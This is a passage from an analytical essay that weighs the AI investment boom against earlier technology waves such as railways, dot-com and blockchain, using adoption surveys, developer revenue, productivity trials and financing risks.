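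2. Financiers put far more money into the new technologies than current demand justifies. This pays for infrastructure that no careful company would have built.
3. Share prices lose touch with earnings, and the market crashes.
4. Governments regulate finance more strictly, and control passes from speculators to companies that want to produce and sell.
5. These companies use the cheap infrastructure, and the rest of the economy reorganises around it. Growth is steadier and benefits more people, until the technology matures.

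Perez identified five such waves, each of which began with a particular event, such as the first public triumph of a new machine.

| Wave | Began | Crash and its aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton mills and canals | 1771 | 1790s |
| Steam engines and railways | 1829 | late 1840s |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | early 1890s |
| Cars, oil and mass production | 1908 | from 1929 |
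| Computers and telecommunications | 1971 | from 2000 |

Unlike Gartner's curve, the theory explains why the people who lost money and the people who benefited were usually different. British shareholders paid for railway track, and telephone companies' lenders paid for fibre, that others later used cheaply. Goldfarb and colleagues add a reason why the downturn is so abrupt. When the large bets failed, the pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture funds could not tell which funds had learned better, so they stopped investing in nearly all of them.

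The order of events is less reliable than Perez's theory suggests. By 1929 Americans owned about 23 million cars, enough for most families, so the car was widely used before the crash. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) uses American railroads as an example of overbuilding. They borrowed too heavily, and many failed in the panic of 1873, but they already had about 70,000 miles of track. Perez could reply that reorganisation matters more than ownership, and that motorways and suburbs came after 1945. This may be true, but it lets the theory's defenders decide afterwards which kind of use counts.

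The dates are flexible in another way. After the 2008 financial crisis, Perez argued that the crashes of 2000 and 2008 were two parts of one turning point. She had also said that the prosperous stage depends on governments making the right choices, so the theory's defenders can blame governments if it does not arrive.

The most serious objection is that Perez chose technologies that had already transformed the economy, so her list could not include a crash that ended a technology's spread. Expert systems also had a crash, but wide use did not follow. Her theory may describe how a technological revolution unfolds, but it cannot help an investor in the middle of a crash decide whether the technology is revolutionary.

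### What the lasting waves had in common

Three features recur in the waves that left products behind. People were paying for the technology before the peak, what they wanted from it was getting cheaper, and companies had built durable assets that others could use.

| Wave | Paid use before the peak | What became cheaper | Assets others could reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | passengers and freight | travel, but not track | track, bridges and land | ordinary use for a century or more |
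| Expert systems | some large companies | computers, but not rules | hardly any | niche use under other names |
| Dot-com boom | internet access and some online shops | computing and data transfer | fibre-optic cable | ordinary use |
| Home 3D printing | hobbyists and designers | printers | hardly any | a hobby and a workshop tool |
| Cloud computing | startups, then large companies | computing and storage | data centres, which the owners kept | ordinary use without a bust |

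Paid use before the peak is good evidence that a technology works for some customers, but not that it will work for all of them. Digital Equipment Corporation saved millions with XCON, and investors assumed that similar systems would work at companies whose experts did work that was harder to put into rules. A technology can also succeed without early paying customers. Google had a popular search engine in 2000 but little revenue, and only later found a way to make money from it through advertising. Social media spread in the same way. For free services, the number of people who come back every day may be a better early sign than sales.

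A technology's falling cost can be misleading if that cost isn't what limits its use. The computers that ran expert systems became cheaper every year, which bankrupted Symbolics but did little for customers, who spent most of their money on people to write and correct rules. Home 3D printers fell from thousands of dollars to a few hundred without becoming a household appliance, because price was not what kept people from using them. Railways lowered costs only for their users. A mile of track cost about the same in 1845 as in 1844, but a train could carry people and coal more cheaply than a coach or a cart.

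Durable assets help only if somebody still wants them. British and American canals were as durable as railway track, but railways took most of their traffic within a few decades, as EconoFact notes. Assets can also be reused for something unrelated to the original technology. Bitcoin miners' grid connections turned out to be valuable for AI, but that isn't evidence either way about whether people need bitcoin. Cloud computing did well without leaving any bargain assets behind, because its builders never had to sell.

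These criteria come from five waves whose endings are known, so they are open to the same objection as Perez's theory. It would be easy to find a sixth wave that broke all of them. Someone watching a boom can find out what customers pay for and whether its price is falling, but it is much harder to judge whether the surplus will find another use. In 2002 the unused fibre was worth very little, and YouTube did not exist until 2005.

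## What use, revenue and trials show about the AI boom

In most earlier waves that left lasting products, customers were paying before the peak and prices were falling. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, there are good figures on customer spending on AI and on its prices, and frequent surveys of how many businesses use it. There is less evidence on whether AI makes those businesses more productive, partly because the tools change while researchers are studying them.

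### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees said yes, up from about 17% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running copy of the results. Large companies use AI most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

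The bureau sends its questions to about 200,000 businesses at a time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 20,000 of them replied in late 2025. With that many replies, chance moves the result by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The larger risk is that the nine in ten businesses that did not reply differ from those that did.

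Businesses' use of AI has also grown roughly as much as they expected. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of a longer version of the survey, found that 18% of businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that they expected the share to reach 22% within six months. From May to July it was between 20.6% and 21.8%. Businesses followed through on these expectations much more than chief information officers did on their 2019 plans for blockchain.

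Much of this use is light. The same study found that 57% of the businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily or almost daily in the previous week. The Census survey counts a business as a user whether one employee asked a chatbot one question or the whole company depends on it.

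### Why the surveys disagree

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18%. A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen found that, with the change, reported use more than doubled among manufacturers and rose by about half among lawyers, consultants and similar firms.

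In October 2026, after the executive order that renamed AI, the bureau changed its wording again and began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note explaining the old name. The share answering yes went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have made much difference. However, 13.9% of businesses now say they do not know whether they use the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), compared with 10% or 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

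Estimates of AI use depend on what researchers count as well as what they ask, so different figures can all be correct. Suppose an economy has 99 businesses with ten employees each and one with 1,000. The large business and 18 of the small ones use AI, so 19% of businesses do. Those 19 businesses employ 1,180 of the 1,990 workers, so 59% of workers have an employer that uses AI. If 500 of the workers use AI themselves, a survey of individual workers will show 25% using it.

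The closest official equivalent is *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), for which researchers interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026 on behalf of Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The share using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). In the same months the American figure was 18% to 20%. British businesses may really be ahead, but an interviewer who explains what counts as AI will probably also get more yeses than an online form.

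Surveys by software companies give much higher figures. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports that 88% of small British businesses surveyed by Intuit, an accounting software company, use AI regularly. Owners who answer a software company's survey are probably keener on software than most owners.

| People or businesses counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, AI used in producing goods or services | late 2025 | about 10% |
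| US businesses, AI used in any function | to 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| The same question, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| British businesses, government survey | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| Small British businesses, Intuit's survey | late 2026 | 88% |

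Allen thinks executives may now feel some pressure to report that their companies use AI, which would push up the 78% figure. The Census series is the most useful for following the boom, because the bureau has asked nearly the same question every two weeks for a year. A figure from another survey can't show growth unless the same surveyors asked the same question before.

### Revenue and losses

Customers' payments are stronger evidence than survey answers. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card company, so they probably describe Ramp's customers better than they describe the average business.

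The AI developers' own accounts are more informative. Anthropic published its third-quarter results in November 2026 as part of its plan to go public. Revenue was nearly $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier and more than the $16.3 billion from the first half of the year (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). It grew about 47% from the second quarter, after growing about 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

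| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Added since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.8 billion | |
| Second | about $11.5 billion | about $6.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | about $5.4 billion |

A falling percentage is normal as a company grows, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars than in the previous quarter.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, meaning that running the business cost that much more than it brought in. It had made an operating profit in the second quarter, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company records the extra value it owes as a loss, although no money has left the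 company. The operating loss is therefore a better measure of how the business is performing.

OpenAI's losses are much larger. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Even without the costs that the adjusted figure leaves out, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

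OpenAI's growth may also have stalled. Its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this finding and includes OpenAI's reply that it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short period, and one large contract could change the trend.

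OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently, so their usual revenue figures are not directly comparable. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue, while OpenAI usually counts $80. In September many newspapers reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios later explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so the two companies may have about the same revenue when it is counted the same way.

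### Longer tasks at lower prices

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take to do the same task, and most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months.

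The measure covers tasks with answers that someone can check, and a 50% success rate saves less than half the time because every attempt has to be checked. Suppose a programmer needs 27 hours to do a task and three hours to check the model's attempt. If the attempt fails half the time and the programmer then has to do the task anyway, the average is 3 + 13.5 = 16.5 hours, a saving of 39%. If checking takes 13.5 hours, the model saves nothing. The time horizon is good evidence that models are improving very quickly, but a company has to know how long its own checking takes before it can tell what the improvement is worth.

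Prices have fallen just as fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. Not every customer pays less in total, since many move to the newest models or give them longer tasks. Benchmark questions are also much more clearly defined than most office work.

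### Trials with workers

The best way to test whether a tool helps is to give it to randomly chosen people and compare them with everyone else. Several large trials of generative AI have done this, and others have used a method close to it.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant to one group at a time. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced worked faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The company did not choose the order at random, but the same pattern appeared in group after group, so chance or a general trend is unlikely to explain it.

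*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with a code-suggesting AI tool completed 26% more tasks, though the likely range is wide, from about 6% to 46%.

METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. That misjudgement is probably the trial's most important finding, because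 most company surveys about AI rely on employees' or managers' own impressions.

METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025. Returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. The experiment had become harder to run because between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These were presumably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger.

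Office work has shown smaller effects. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 employees at 66 companies, some of them randomly chosen to receive an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the amount and type of their other work did not detectably change. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official pay records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours.

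### From faster tasks to company results

A company can gain much less from AI than its fastest employees do. Suppose AI makes certain tasks 25% faster, which cuts the time they take by 20%. If these tasks are 15% of the company's work, it saves 3% of its working time. If only a third of the employees who do these tasks use AI, it saves 1%. Prices or the weather can easily change an ordinary company's sales by more than that in a year, so its managers would not notice the difference.

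That may be why executives report so little effect from AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their companies actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Those who used AI themselves did so for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

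Company accounts show a somewhat larger effect from AI than executives notice. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used data on more than 12,000 European companies and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%, without reducing employment in the short run. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large companies. Well-run companies may adopt AI sooner, which would produce a gap in output per worker even if AI did nothing. To reduce this problem, the economists matched each European company with similar American ones and used the American companies' adoption in place of its own. This helps only if the companies are well matched.

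How a company uses AI may matter more than whether it uses it. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning ran a randomised trial with 515 startups and showed half of them case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Unlike a hospital or a bank, a startup can change how it works in a week, and a few very successful companies can strongly affect average revenue in a group this size. The trial is still the best evidence that AI's small effects in most companies come partly from adding it to old routines.

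All of these studies lag behind the technology. The executives were thinking mainly of 2023 to 2025, when models could complete only short tasks on their own. The figures are a fair account of what companies had gained by the start of 2026, but they are probably too low for the end of that year.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

In August 2025 newspapers reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing, based on *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences.

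For AI systems built for a particular task, they found that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into regular use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded, close to the share of AI projects that had met expectations in IBM's survey of chief executives. General chatbots did much better. Half the organisations had piloted them and 40% had put them into use, so four in five pilots succeeded.

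The definition of success was also demanding and imprecise. A system counted only if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Most companies do not measure either for a single piece of software, so a pilot with no measured benefit may still have had one. The sample was small as well. If the percentages came mainly from the 52 organisations, 5% is about three of them, and one more success would have changed the headline failure rate to 93%.

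The researchers may also have had an interest in the report's conclusion that companies should move to systems that remember and learn, since NANDA develops ways for AI agents to work together. Even so, many companies bought AI systems that did not fit their work. The report also found that systems bought from outside suppliers reached regular use about twice as often as those that companies built themselves.

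### What Gartner expects of AI agents

In Gartner's 2026 figures, 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, mostly organisations large enough to have a chief information officer. Agents are a newer product than the systems in the MIT study. Some of those counted may be relabelled chatbots, and "deployed" can mean a single agent in one department.

Gartner's other well-known figure, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, is a forecast, not a count of cancelled projects. Gartner first published it in June 2025, citing rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. The forecast could easily come true without showing much about agents, since companies routinely cancel software projects, and a company that tries five agents and keeps three has cancelled 40%.

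### AI and blockchain after four years

Companies' interest in blockchain apart from bitcoin took off around 2015, so the fourth year of that boom was about 2019. Only some measures exist for both the blockchain and AI booms, and few of them match exactly.

| Measure | Blockchain, about 2019 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using it | 1% of chief information officers (Gartner, 2018) | 17% for agents (Gartner); 25% of US businesses for any AI |
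| Organisations planning to | 60% within three years | more than 60% within two years, for agents |
| Customers' spending | about $2.9 billion in the year (IDC forecast) | about $27 billion in one quarter, at Anthropic and OpenAI alone |
| Gartner's forecast of trouble | companies would have to replace 90% of their platforms by 2021 | companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 |
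| Outside evidence of results | none for any of 43 aid projects (2018) | several trials, mostly showing modest gains |
| Improvement | bitcoin still limited to about seven payments a second | time horizon up from about one hour to as much as 27 in 20 months |

Blockchain and AI look similar in the rows about plans and predictions, but AI is far ahead in the rows about what people have used, paid for or tested. The spending figures aren't fully comparable, because IDC counted companies' spending on blockchain projects, while the AI developers also sell to private individuals. Even so, at the current rate, customers' spending with the AI developers is about 37 times IDC's estimate, and consumer subscriptions can't account for a gap that large.

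The last row reflects a difference in design. Bitcoin's network makes mining harder whenever miners bring faster computers, so blocks still arrive about every ten minutes. Faster computers make the network harder to attack, but they do not increase the number of payments it can handle or make each one cheaper.

A later start date would make blockchain look somewhat better. If its boom began in 2017, the fourth year was 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were at a record high and exchanges were earning billions of dollars in trading fees. Those fees were real revenue, but they fell by more than half at the largest American exchange the following year because they came from trading an asset whose price had stopped rising.

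### The financial case for caution

The strongest doubts about the AI boom concern how developers and cloud companies are paying for it. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, and its computing payments outside that total are estimated at $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Together these exceed $1 trillion, or about 15 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

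If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years and computing took 60% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would need annual revenue of about $150 billion, a little more than twice its current level. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be enough, but if growth stopped now, Anthropic could not pay.

Established technology companies are borrowing as well. The Bank of England said in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that those prices depend on AI delivering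 the profits investors expect.

Meta's financing of a data centre in Louisiana is an example of what the Bank may mean by complex and opaque. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion for the project through a separate company. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of that company, and Meta rents the building from it. The money does not appear in Meta's accounts as debt, so anyone who looks only at Meta's borrowing will underestimate what Meta has promised to pay.

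Circular financing means that companies are one another's customers and investors. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Such deals can make sense for everyone involved, because Anthropic needs computing capacity more than cash and its suppliers want a share of its growth.

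A chipmaker's own investment can come back to it as sales and look like demand. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has bought anything. If the developer later fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer. Telephone equipment makers had the same double loss after 2000 because they had lent their customers the money to buy equipment.

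Some former bitcoin miners are now at the end of such a chain. Core Scientific depends on rent from CoreWeave, which earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft and later signed contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips and owns some of its shares. Repayment of a bank loan to Core Scientific therefore depends in part on how many people pay for ChatGPT, though the bank may think it is financing a building.

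### Demand that customers already pay for

Defenders of the spending reply that people are already buying what these data centres produce. Anthropic's customers paid it 12 times as much as a year earlier, and its complaint about expensive short-term contracts suggests that it had more demand than its computers could serve. The telephone companies of 2001, by contrast, had a surplus of cable. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also make large profits from other businesses, so they could survive a bad investment in AI, unlike a company that had only a fibre network.

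This is good evidence against the claim that nobody wants the product, and it is the clearest difference from the blockchain boom. It is weaker evidence that the commitments are justified, because they are for computing that customers have not yet bought. Current revenue pays for the computers now in use, but the data centres due in 2029 will need customers to spend several times more, at a time when a given level of performance will cost a small fraction of what it does now.

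Some of today's demand also depends on investors. A startup that raises $20 million and spends $5 million of it on AI models is a paying customer, but it may stop paying if it can't raise money again. OpenAI also loses money at its current prices. If customers had to pay the full cost, including research into new models, some would buy less. It is impossible to tell how much less from the published accounts, because they do not separate what OpenAI spends on serving customers from what it spends on research.

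### How a useful technology can lose money

Sellers and users of a technology share its benefit, and competition decides the split. Suppose investors spend $50 billion on a data centre whose chips stay useful for five years, and customers would pay up to $40 billion a year for the work it does. To recover their money with a 10% annual return, the investors need about $13.2 billion a year after running costs.

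| Income after running costs, per year | What investors get back over five years | Result for investors | Customers' gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.2 billion | $66 billion | a 10% annual return | about $27 billion |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | their money back | about $30 billion |
| $8 billion | $40 billion | a loss of $10 billion | about $32 billion |

The work is worth the same to customers in every row, and they gain the most when investors lose money. The last column leaves out running costs, which customers also pay. Prices fall if competitors build too much capacity or find a way to do the same work on fewer chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest that developers find such ways constantly.

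Investors can lose money on a company that does well if they pay too much for its shares. Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its annual revenue has since tripled, but its shares did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

Debt determines who bears the loss and how quickly. If the investors in the example had put in $50 billion of their own money, an income of $8 billion a year would be disappointing, but the data centre would keep running. If they had borrowed $40 billion of it at 7% over five years, they would owe about $9.8 billion a year and default. The data centre would still work, and a buyer who paid the lenders $20 billion for it could charge the same low prices and make a good profit.
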